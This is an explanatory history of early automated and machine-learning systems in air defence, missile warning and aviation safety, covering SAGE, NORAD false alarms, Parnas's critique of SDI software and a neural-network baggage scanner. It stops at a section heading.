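# Early automation and machine learning in defence and air traffic control: how the systems were tested, approved and overseen

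## What were these systems, and how much of them was machine learning?

In the 1950s the United States Air Force began using computers to track every aircraft near the country's borders, a job that rooms of people had done by telephone and by hand. Over the following decades, armed forces and aviation authorities also began using computers to warn air traffic controllers of converging aircraft, instruct pilots to climb or descend, pick out suspicious suitcases, and aim guns and missiles. These were all narrow systems, meaning that each was built for one defined task with a limited set of inputs and outputs. A collision alarm, for example, takes in distances and altitudes and can only put out instructions such as "climb".

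Some of these systems were early artificial intelligence, but most did not use machine learning. Programmers wrote down conditions, and a computer checked them very fast and around the clock. Machine learning came late and mostly in peripheral roles. This matters to anyone who hopes to borrow the methods that kept these systems safe, because how a tester can examine a decision rule depends largely on how the rule was made.

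### The systems and their dates

The oldest of these systems is SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air defence network that drew on radars across the United States. The project started in 1951 and was fully deployed in 1963, according to *The SAGE Story*, a short history by MITRE, the nonprofit company that engineered the network. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which designed it, dates its retirement to 1983. *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the engineers involved, describes a program of 75,000 instructions that followed aircraft and guided weapons towards them. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre, and they, rather than the program, identified the aircraft and committed the weapons.

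Three weapon systems followed in the 1980s. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. Aegis, which connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, went to sea in 1983. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system against aircraft and, after later upgrades, ballistic missiles. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) dates the first Phalanx aboard a US warship to 1980 and the first fully operational Patriot to 1985.

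In civil aviation, US controllers began receiving computer alerts about converging and dangerously low aircraft in the mid-1970s. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, warns pilots in the cockpit and works independently of equipment on the ground. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US has required it on commercial aircraft with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993. Its successor, ACAS X, got its first US technical standard in 2018. Airport security was also automated. A scanner that reached airports in 1989 exposed checked baggage to neutrons to detect nitrogen, which is common in explosives.

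| System | Task | Dates | How the decision rule came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Track aircraft, guide interceptors | Fully operational 1963, retired 1983 | People wrote it |
| Controllers' alerts | Warn of converging or low aircraft | From the mid-1970s | People wrote it |
| Phalanx | Shoot down missiles close to a ship | From 1980 | People wrote it |
| Aegis | Track and engage threats to a fleet | From 1983 | People wrote it |
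| Patriot | Shoot down aircraft and missiles | From 1985 | People wrote it |
| Neutron baggage scanner | Find explosives in checked bags | At airports from 1989 | Trained on examples |
| TCAS | Tell pilots how to avoid a collision | US requirement from the end of 1993 | People wrote it |
| ACAS X | The same task as TCAS | US standard in 2018 | An optimiser computed it |

The entries for the three weapons are less certain than the others because Watts and Bode worked from open sources, including the makers' marketing. They warn that many technical capabilities are not public and that accounts of the automated features sometimes contradict each other. "People wrote it" is the best reading of the public record, but no outsider has examined the code.

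### Four ways to make a decision rule

Suppose an engineer has to build an alarm that warns a pilot when another aircraft gets too close. The instruments supply the distance between the two aircraft and their closing speed.

A rule-based system makes decisions by following conditions written by people. For example, an engineer can write a rule that divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed and sounds an alarm if the result is under 25 seconds. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so the result is 24 seconds and the alarm sounds. Anyone can read this rule, work it through by hand and argue about whether 25 is the right number. TCAS is also a rule-based system, though it is far more elaborate than this example.

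In a second method, people choose the form of the rule and use data to set its numbers. Radar measures distance with some error, so engineers can compare several thousand measurements with known positions, calculate how widely the errors scatter, and set the alarm's safety margin to match. A reviewer can still read the rule but must also ask where the data came from, because errors measured on clear days over flat country may be a poor guide to those in a mountain storm.

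In the third method, people specify the goal and a computer works out the rule. They assign a penalty to a collision and a much smaller one to an unneeded alarm, and supply a model of how likely aircraft are to turn, climb or hold their course. For each possible situation, an optimiser then stores the action with the lowest expected penalty. If a collision carries 10,000 times the penalty of an alarm, and an alarm always prevents the collision, sounding it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. That threshold follows from the penalties and is not chosen directly. ACAS X was developed this way. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) describes it as a joint programme of the FAA and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, meant to improve on the TCAS logic's efficiency and operational acceptability. Reviewers of an optimised system have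 two new things to dispute, the penalties and the model, and a very large table to check.

The last method is training. People collect recorded encounters and label each one dangerous or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, often a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. The result is a trained system, meaning that its decision rule is fitted to example data. The finished model may contain thousands of numbers, none of which means anything by itself, so it has no readable threshold, such as "25 seconds", for a reviewer to question. Reviewers can inspect the examples and test the model on new ones, but they have to infer the rest of its behaviour.

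These methods are not sharply separated. Estimating a single error margin and training a neural network both involve fitting numbers to data. They differ mostly in how many numbers are fitted and whether a person can interpret them. Real systems also combine the methods. For example, a weapon with hand-written firing rules may depend on a radar tracker whose settings were chosen using statistics.

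On this scale, learning entered at two main points. One was the classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as bags with and without explosives. The neutron scanner is the clearest example among the eight. SAGE's designers gave this kind of work to people. Everett and colleagues wrote that operators could recognise certain patterns "more rapidly and meaningfully than any of our present computers".

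The other use of machine learning was in testing. Engineers cannot safely measure how often a collision alarm works by flying airliners at each other, so they fit an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft move when close together, to radar recordings. They use it to simulate many encounters and count how many end in a collision or near-collision with and without the alarm. An error in the encounter model can make a poor alarm look good, although it cannot steer an aircraft because the model is used only in testing.

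### What testers mean by their words

Four terms recur in the history of these systems, and people outside engineering often use them as synonyms. The example of a household smoke alarm is enough to show how they differ.

Verification checks that a system was built to its specification, while validation checks that the system, as specified, does the job it is needed for. If a smoke alarm's specification calls for a siren within 30 seconds once smoke reaches a certain density, a technician can verify the alarm by putting it in a chamber, pumping in smoke of that density and timing the siren. The alarm may pass and still be useless, because a smouldering sofa can fill a bedroom with poisonous gas before the smoke is thick enough to trigger it. Validation can reveal this problem, but verification cannot, because the fault is in the specification.

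Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets a published standard. It is only as good as that standard, so a certified smoke alarm can fail in a sofa fire if the standard doesn't cover such fires. In an operational test, ordinary users try the system under conditions close to real use. If the alarm is tried in two hundred homes for a winter, some families will take the battery out because it goes off whenever someone makes toast. Laboratory tests do not reveal this. Service experience is the later record of how the system behaves in actual use, and for some faults it is the first real test.

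Weapons pose a difficulty that smoke alarms don't, because an adversary, unlike smoke, can change its behaviour to defeat the system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original US policy directive on the subject, calls for verification, validation and operational testing, and requires that weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

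### Moving the threshold

Almost every system in the table produces an alarm, and two numbers measure how good an alarm is. The probability of detection is the share of real threats or hazards that trigger it. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger it. Neither number is enough on its own, because a scanner that flags every suitcase has a perfect probability of detection but a false alarm rate of 100%.

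The two are linked because most detectors give each case a score and sound the alarm when the score is above some threshold. For example, a baggage scanner might score every bag from 0 to 100. Bombs tend to score high and clothes low, but a leather jacket or a large cheese may score higher than a small bomb. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Probability of detection | False alarm rate | Harmless bags flagged per million |
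|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 20% | 200,000 |
| 60 | 90% | 5% | 50,000 |
| 80 | 70% | 1% | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 cuts missed bombs from 30 in 100 to 2 in 100, but multiplies needless searches by twenty. No threshold minimises both. Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, a name that comes from radar. Changing the threshold only moves the operator to another point on the same curve. Getting a better curve requires a better sensor, a better scoring rule or more information about the bag.

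The rarer bombs are, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. Suppose one bag in a million holds a bomb. At a threshold of 60, the scanner catches nine bombs out of ten, but for every million bags it flags on average 0.9 bombs and 50,000 harmless bags. About one alarm in 55,000 is real, so a screener could work for a whole career without seeing a real one.

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40, the lowest setting, catches an extra 0.08 bombs per million bags and requires 150,000 more searches, or about 1.9 million searches for each additional bomb. At five dollars a search, that comes to about 9.4 million dollars per bomb, which is cheap for protecting an airliner full of people. On these figures the lowest threshold is easily worth it, but they leave out the longer queues and the effect on screeners, who may stop looking hard after thousands of leather jackets. If that happens, the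 probability that the scanner and screener together detect a bomb falls below 98%.

Some unwelcome alarms occur even when the detector works correctly. Two aircraft may be converging in a way that triggers an alarm, while the controller knows that one of them is about to level off as instructed. The resulting warning, called a nuisance alert, follows the system's rules but gives the user no useful information. Better radar will not prevent it. The trade-off between false alarms and missed detections changes again with weapons, because a false alarm can result in a missile fired at a friendly aircraft.

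### Advising, acting unless stopped, acting alone

The systems differ in whether a person has to act on an alarm. Some, such as the controllers' alerts and TCAS, only advise, and a person who hears the warning moves the aircraft or has it moved. Other systems act unless a person stops them, and a few act with nobody able to intervene.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) classifies weapons by who or what selects the target, not by how much of the system is automated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once someone has switched it on. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and stop the engagement. A homing missile that steers itself for miles still counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose its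 target.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the first phrase with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with operator-supervised ones. The article followed a White House order to review the directive within 90 days, so the official wording may change. US policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to common belief, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The 2012 version of the directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets.

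Phalanx had been doing this for three decades by then. In its automatic mode, according to Watts and Bode, the search radar picks up a threat at about ten miles, a second radar locks on at five, and the gun opens fire at about two. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the eight miles between detection and firing in less than a minute. The crew can override the gun, but this gives them much less control than it suggests, because they have to notice a mistake, be sure of it and act in that time.

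A weapon's level of autonomy is not necessarily fixed, and it depends on orders and procedures as much as on engineering. Phalanx has a manual mode as well as an automatic one. Watts and Bode collected descriptions of Patriot that range from a system in which a human makes the final launch decision to one capable of near-autonomous operation, and the mode the crew selects accounts for at least part of the difference. Just Security describes a recent parallel, the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself but whose operators have had to approve each strike.

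How much a system could do without a human had little to do with whether it learned. Parr's *An Introduction to Automation and Artificial Intelligence* sets out a scale of automation from 0 to 5 on which the semi-autonomous level already includes "continuously learning from experience". The older systems do not fit this scale. Phalanx could open fire without a human decision but learned nothing from one engagement to the next. The neutron scanner did depend on training, but it could only flag a suitcase for somebody to check.

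## How was air defence tested when no attack came?

SAGE was in service from 1958 to 1983 and never faced an enemy bomber, so the Air Force had to judge it by trial flights, simulated raids and exercises in which friendly crews played the attackers. The later network for detecting Soviet missiles never faced a real attack either, but it reported several false ones, from which its engineers learned things that no planned test had revealed.

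### From echo to track

A radar measures the distance and direction of whatever reflects its pulses, but a single echo does not show where an aircraft is heading. SAGE's computer converted the echoes from many radars into positions on one map, then compared each new position with the predicted positions of the aircraft it was already tracking. An airliner at 480 knots covers two nautical miles in 15 seconds, so its next echo after that time should lie about two miles further along the same line. If there was an echo near that point, the computer added it to the aircraft's track and corrected its estimates of speed and heading. An echo that fitted no prediction could be a new aircraft, birds or rain. This method works well for aircraft that fly steadily and keep apart, but it can lose one that turns hard or swap the tracks of two that cross.

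Operators identified the tracks. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes them pointing a "light gun" at a blip on the screen and pulling the trigger to mark it P, for pending. If the track matched a flight plan, the P became an F for friendly or, in exercises, a K for "faker", a friendly aircraft playing the enemy. In everyday service, operators tried to contact a stray aircraft by radio, and if that failed, an interceptor took off within minutes to look at it.

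### Trials on Cape Cod

The early case for automation rested on forecasts, because no computerised defence existed yet. McMullen reports in *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, an official history, that in late 1950 some analysts expected the radar network then under construction to stop only 5 to 30% of attacking bombers. A group of scientists who met in the summer of 1952 put the figure at 20% at best, and thought that new technology could raise it to 60 or 70%. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, was less ambitious, and told Congress in 1953 that a defence that stopped a quarter of the attackers would be highly capable.

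In September 1950, engineers demonstrated at Hanscom Field, near Boston, that a digital computer could use radar data. They then connected a group of radars on Cape Cod to Whirlwind, an experimental computer at MIT. According to MITRE, formal trials ran from October 1953 to June 1954, with test flights two afternoons a week.

An improved version followed, and *Test Program for 1954 Cape Cod System* (1955) planned its tests around the aircraft and ground equipment available and asked for 21 staff. It also said that enough people had to be kept for further development once the equipment was running, because the first operation was expected to expose faults. From 1955, Lincoln Laboratory ran the next stage, an experimental sector that was a working portion of the future network. FortWiki's *Experimental SAGE Subsector* dates the end of that work to 1958, when the first operational centre opened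 at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey.

Testing with real aircraft was expensive, and a few aircraft could not fill a radar screen as a mass raid would. In the early 1950s, psychologists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, built a mock control centre in California, fed crews artificial radar pictures and watched how they coped as the traffic grew. The Air Force turned the idea into the System Training Program, which supplied simulated raids to real stations. Crews responded to them at their own consoles and afterwards discussed what they had missed. The programme could repeat the same raid as often as needed, with far more bombers than the Air Force could spare. It mainly tested the crews, though, and the quality of its raids depended on the scripts.

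### What the bombers did

The most realistic tests were three exercises called Sky Shield, held in 1960, 1961 and 1962. The United States and Canada grounded civilian aircraft for up to 12 hours while bombers flew in over the Arctic and both coasts. In the first exercise, about 360 interceptors faced 310 bombers. In the second, a fighter "shot down" the leading British Vulcan bomber near Labrador, but the other Vulcans got through and landed in Newfoundland.

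The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command in charge, kept most of the results, which were poor, secret until 1997. Smithsonian magazine reports that nearly half of the low-level flights escaped detection. Of the flights that radar did detect, 40% then evaded tracking by changing their altitude or formation. SAGE tracked aircraft for less than a third of the distance they flew within radar coverage. If the bombers had been Soviet, the defenders would have intercepted at most a quarter of them, leaving more than 230 bombers from a force the size of the one in the first exercise.

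The figure of a quarter met Vandenberg's standard, but it was much closer to the 20% forecast for the old defences than to the 60 or 70% hoped for from new ones. The comparison is rough because SAGE was not fully deployed until 1963, and General Laurence Kuter, NORAD's commander, said flight-safety rules and the absence of simulated nuclear explosions had distorted many of the results. Some of the distortion made the defence look more effective than it was, since a real enemy would have flown lower than the exercise rules allowed, where radar coverage was weakest, and would have destroyed some of the radars.

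The attackers learned from the exercises too. *Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the US bomber force's own tactics, and that the force switched from high-altitude formations to single aircraft flying low. The defenders' figures therefore came from tests against tactics that the bombers were about to abandon, and Soviet planners could have made the same change.

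### Why a script leaves things out

NORAD had prepared for advanced electronic jamming, but in the exercises the attackers defeated SAGE's tracking with chaff, clouds of metal-coated filaments that bombers had been dropping since the Second World War. There was so much of it that operators had to go back to tracking by hand, and by the time they could make out the bombers, the aircraft were well within range of their targets.

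To simulate a raid, somebody has to write down how many bombers come, by which routes, how fast, how high and with what jamming, and then has to model the echoes they would produce. The computer under test receives only what follows from those choices. Random variation helps less than it seems to. A program can draw the number of bombers at random from 10 to 500, but it will never produce chaff unless someone has written chaff into it. Running ten thousand raids instead of ten gives a better estimate of performance against that kind of raid and no information about any other. (Even for that kind, there are statistical limits on what testing can show about very rare failures.)

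The problem gets worse when the same people, or people with the same training, write both the system and the test. Suppose both groups assume that bombers stay above 5,000 feet. The system will then pass verification on every run, and no one will notice that validation has failed. Live exercises partly avoid this because pilots improvise. Some Sky Shield crews flew lower than their orders allowed and strayed from their assigned patterns, and NORAD had to send up reserve fighters to identify them. These departures from the plan were probably among the more realistic parts of the exercise.

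### The moon over Greenland

By 1960 the Air Force also had to watch for ballistic missiles, which would arrive about half an hour after launch. It built three giant radar stations, the first at Thule in Greenland. Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964* explains that each search radar at Thule projected two flat beams, or fans, one above the other. The computer could estimate an object's trajectory from its position and speed, and predict where it would land. In 1957 the Air Force had told the builders to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. A tester working from that requirement would have simulated meteors and perhaps the northern lights.

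The radar at Thule began initial operation on 1 October 1960. Four days later the moon rose through the radar's lower fan and, 20 minutes after that, through the upper one, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest. An echo from the edge of the radar's range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, returns in roughly three hundredths of a second. Echoes from the moon took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. On the screens they looked like echoes from much nearer missiles, because the radar had sent out many more pulses in the meantime and nothing showed which pulse an echo came from.

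Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that accounts of the reaction to the alarm differ. *Time* described a "frantic flap" across the continent. Ray says NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had predicted no impacts. Ray's account is easier to believe because it draws on Air Force records and gives a specific reason, although an official history is unlikely to dwell on panic.

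From then on, engineers kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, but other false alarms followed. Passing vehicles and maintenance equipment near the antennas caused electrical interference, so technicians fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the equipment into shielded rooms. Staff had reason to doubt these alarms because they appeared in only one of the radar's two fans. Satellites and their debris crossed both fans, so staff could not use the same check for them. A modification in July 1961 solved this problem. The moon, vehicles and satellites had all caused false alarms within nine months of service, and none of them was on Ray's list of what the radar was supposed to ignore.

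### A test mistaken for an attack

By the late 1970s, NORAD's computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado combined data from satellites and radars. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system after several false alerts. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they describe the use of both kinds of sensor as a critical feature of the design. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while the radars track the missile itself. A fire on the ground may resemble a launch to a heat sensor, but it won't show up on radar as a flying object.

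Suspicious signals were common. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, about one every four days, on top of 3,703 routine ones. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. No one had ever called the next level of conference, which included the president. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also investigated. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), lists five threat assessment conferences, while Hart and Goldwater count only the first four.

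| Date | What set it off |
|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar in Oregon picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live computers |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in training, and one seemed to be heading for the United States |
| 3 June 1980 | A component in a communications computer failed |
| 6 June 1980 | The same component failed again during testing |

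In November 1979 NORAD was testing software on the computers it used to watch for missiles. A simulated Soviet attack got into the live displays, which showed 1,400 incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Within a minute, Brown wrote, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed signs that the attack was not real. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none. The officers could see this because the sensors also sent data to their command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers.

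Brown said it took under six minutes to reach a firm conclusion, while the National Security Archive says it took eight. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

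Brown's first remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then spent $16 million on a working copy of its computers at another site and moved software testing there. The second remedy was better because it didn't depend on people remembering a rule. The test computer had no connection to the live displays, so it couldn't make missiles appear on them.

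### The failing chip

The false alarms of June 1980 began with a message used to check the communication lines. NORAD sent it continuously to the other command posts, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed nothing. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. An airborne command post in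 the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way.

Three days later, before the separate test site had opened, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred at 3:38 p.m., and the bomber crews again started their engines.

In his follow-up memorandum to President Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown blamed three weaknesses: the chip, programs that checked too little for errors, and NORAD staff's inability to see what they were sending. He thought that correcting any one of them beforehand would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner. A simple error check adds a digit computed from the rest of the message, so that a later change shows up as a mismatch. NORAD's system, however, removed and restored these checks as messages passed from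 one part to the next. If a fault altered a message between those two steps, the system would attach a new check that matched the wrong numbers.

Engineers installed a stronger error-checking code, the cyclic redundancy check, which catches bursts of errors that simpler checks miss. The sender treats the whole message as one long number, divides it by an agreed number and sends the remainder with the message. NORAD also changed the line-test message to stop it resembling an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. At Strategic Air Command, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' under most conditions before sending crews to their aircraft. Nobody knew why the chip had failed, and the system contained 552 circuit boards of generally similar design, so the engineers could not rule out another bad chip. The changes made it less likely that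 one could start an alert.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, since people had correctly judged the false data at every step. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured in *The Limits of Safety*, one of the main histories of these incidents. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same errors could have led more nervous officers to launch bombers, or worse, if they had happened during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. Sagan also thinks that blaming a cheap chip let officials avoid asking what was wrong with the organisation.

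The evidence supports the senators' account of what happened and Sagan's view of how far to rely on it. Independent sensors exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 within minutes, but the false data in June 1980 were also so implausible that they were easier to recognise as false. Hart and Goldwater themselves wondered whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that came amid false data. NORAD had also learned little from its smaller errors. Its spokesmen guessed that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the false events were continuing.

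### Parnas and the untestable shield

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Its software would have to tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising on the project and resigned in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argued that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust such software.

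The argument starts from the fact that a small change in input can completely change what a program does, whereas most other engineered things respond gradually. If a bridge sags slightly under 10 tonnes and slightly more under 20, an engineer can be confident about how it will behave under 15. But a program that works perfectly for one input can behave absurdly for the next, because a single changed digit may send it down a different branch. Testing some cases therefore proves little about similar ones, and a large program has far too many cases to test them all.

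People still rely on large programs every day because, Parnas explained, programmers correct them in use. The US military flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. "It is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable," Parnas wrote. Programmers couldn't correct SDI this way, because its first realistic use would be in a nuclear war, which would end too quickly for them to fix anything. The enemy would also choose the decoys and could destroy part of the computer network. Programs can be built to survive the loss of components, but Parnas had seen this work only where failures were predictable, unlikely and independent, and an attacker would deliberately cause failures that didn't meet those conditions.

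Parnas also considered two possible solutions, mathematical proof and artificial intelligence. A proof could show that the program met its specification, but the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Proof tools have since handled much larger programs, but a proof of any size doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and nobody knew enough about the attack to write a reliable specification. Artificial intelligence in 1985 often meant rules collected from human experts. Developers added a rule whenever the old ones failed, and Parnas trusted the resulting programs even less than ordinary badly structured ones, because no one could tell when they would fail.

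Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) included serious computer scientists. Bowyer (2002) describes a debate at MIT in which Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left, and Charles Seitz argued against Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum. The panel proposed using many loosely connected parts, each simple enough to test separately, instead of one tightly coordinated program. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* recommended exhaustive simulated attacks. It argued that a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one, so it would have to treat each simulation as real, and commanders would see how it performed under realistic conditions.

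A computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one, as NORAD demonstrated by accident in November 1979. This is no evidence that the simulation is realistic, because a computer will process any input it receives, including input that looks nothing like a real attack. SAGE had trouble with chaff and Thule with the moon, and a reasonable person could easily have left either condition out of a script. Testing the parts separately is more promising, although it cannot show how the surviving parts would work together after an attack had destroyed the rest.

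Parnas's argument is weaker against systems that only give warning. The Soviet Union kept test-firing missiles, and the American satellites compared each new heat source with signatures recorded from earlier launches, so these launches regularly tested detection on real targets. There was no such test for shooting down a mass attack with unknown decoys. Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count*, the main history of the dispute, describes how computer scientists struggled to get such points across. Physicists could calculate how much power a laser needed, but computer scientists had no comparable formula for the risk of complicated software.

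The United States never built the shield that Reagan proposed. It did use Patriot, a much smaller missile defence system, in war, where Patriot shot down friendly aircraft.

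## What happened when trained classifiers left the laboratory?

A trained system is limited by the examples people collect for it, much as a simulated raid is limited to what people write into it. American photo interpreters evaluated a trained classifier in the 1960s and dropped it. A quarter of a century later, the FAA used one in airport baggage scanners and tried to make airlines buy the scanners before anyone had established how small a bomb they needed to detect.

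### Perceptrons, tanks and the weather

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. A grid of 20 by 20 light sensors recorded an image, and training adjusted 512 variable resistors to improve the machine's answers. The CIA's National Photographic Interpretation Center evaluated it from 1963 to 1966, as O'Connor found in *Undercover Algorithm* (2022), a study of declassified files. Spy planes and satellites were sending back more film than the centre's staff could examine, even with enormous overtime. John Cain, who ran the centre's research, hoped that a machine could do the first scan of photographs in which nothing important had changed.

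The Perceptron was never used outside the laboratory. Cain's staff reported in June 1963 that such machines needed every image converted to a standard scale and orientation first, because the same object seen from another height or angle was in effect a new pattern. According to O'Connor, Rosenblatt also had only a handful of training images, and computers were far too slow. The centre's next contract for automatic target recognition, in January 1966, did not include the Perceptron, and the machine went to the Smithsonian a year later.

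In 1964 Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, at the electronics company Philco, published a method for recognising tanks in aerial photographs. It used layers of simple units, each adding up weighted inputs and switching on if the total passed a limit. They calculated the weights statistically instead of correcting them after each mistake. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, quotes Kanal recalling that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The promised funding then went to a group working on a rival optical technique.

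This work may lie behind the best-known cautionary tale in machine learning. In the usual version, the Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on photographs held back for testing, then fails on new ones. Someone notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

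There is very little evidence that this happened. Gwern collected dozens of versions, and they disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and what the network had learned. In some, the tanks were photographed on sunny days. In a version told by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the photographs differ because a laboratory developed two rolls of film differently. No version leads back to a report or a named project. The blogger jefftk points out in *Detecting Tanks* that even the earliest sources call the story a "legend" or "possibly apocryphal".

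In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered a likely origin of the tank story. He remembered attending a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked this. If the speaker was describing the Philco work, as Gwern guesses, the objection was probably wrong, because Kanal and Randall first processed each picture with a Laplacian, an operation that compares the brightness of each point with that of its neighbours. If a point measures 120 and its neighbours average 100, the difference is 20, and it remains 20 if the whole picture is made 50 units brighter. The network could still have learned to detect sunshine, though, because sunshine also casts shadows, and their edges would survive the operation.

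The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the story as incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, with Gwern's debunking attached as a report. Classifiers do make the kind of mistake the story describes, though, and Minsky had a better example. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students, using pictures of the scores. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner usually differed between the two sets, which was enough to sort them. The friend checked and confirmed that the perceptron had been relying on those notes.

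### Finding nitrogen in a suitcase

The baggage scanner is much better documented than the tanks. The FAA began paying for research on explosives detectors in 1977, and by the mid-1980s most of the money went to thermal neutron analysis. The scanner exposes a suitcase to slow neutrons from a radioactive source. Nitrogen in the suitcase absorbs some of the neutrons and gives off gamma rays. Sensors around the chamber count the gamma rays, and a computer uses the counts to determine whether to sound an alarm.

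Most common explosives are rich in nitrogen, but so are wool, leather, nylon and plastic ski boots. The machine measured nitrogen, so the classifier had to distinguish explosives from harmless items in luggage.

The manufacturer, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), first used linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical technique that multiplies each reading by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Analysts choose the weights that best separate sample bags with explosives from those without. The rule is short enough to work through by hand, but rigid. For example, a nitrogen reading might be suspicious in a small bag but normal in a large one full of sweaters. A weighted sum can subtract a fixed amount for a bag's size, but it cannot make the nitrogen reading count for less in a large bag.

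SAIC worked around this problem by sorting luggage into groups by size and setting the machine separately for each group. Russell reports in *Neural Networks* that this was slow and inefficient, and that the deadline for the FAA contract was approaching. The company switched to a neural network and delivered on time.

A neural network passes the readings through a layer of intermediate units before reaching a decision. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and responds strongly only when that sum is high enough. One unit might respond to high readings in small bags and another to high readings in large ones, so a single network can handle bags of every size. (Units in real networks are seldom this easy to interpret.) SAIC set the weights by backpropagation. The training program compares the network's output for a labelled bag with the correct answer, works backwards to find how much each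 weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this for many bags.

The training data came from field tests of a prototype scanner. In *Detection of explosives in checked airline baggage using an artificial neural system*, Shea and Lin (1989), who worked for SAIC, compared the network with discriminant analysis on these data. They reported that the network did better "over a substantial range", which implies that it was no better outside that range. Both methods used readings from the same machine, so the comparison is a fair test of which made better use of them. It can't show how either would perform on luggage from another airport or in the ski season.

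### An order to buy

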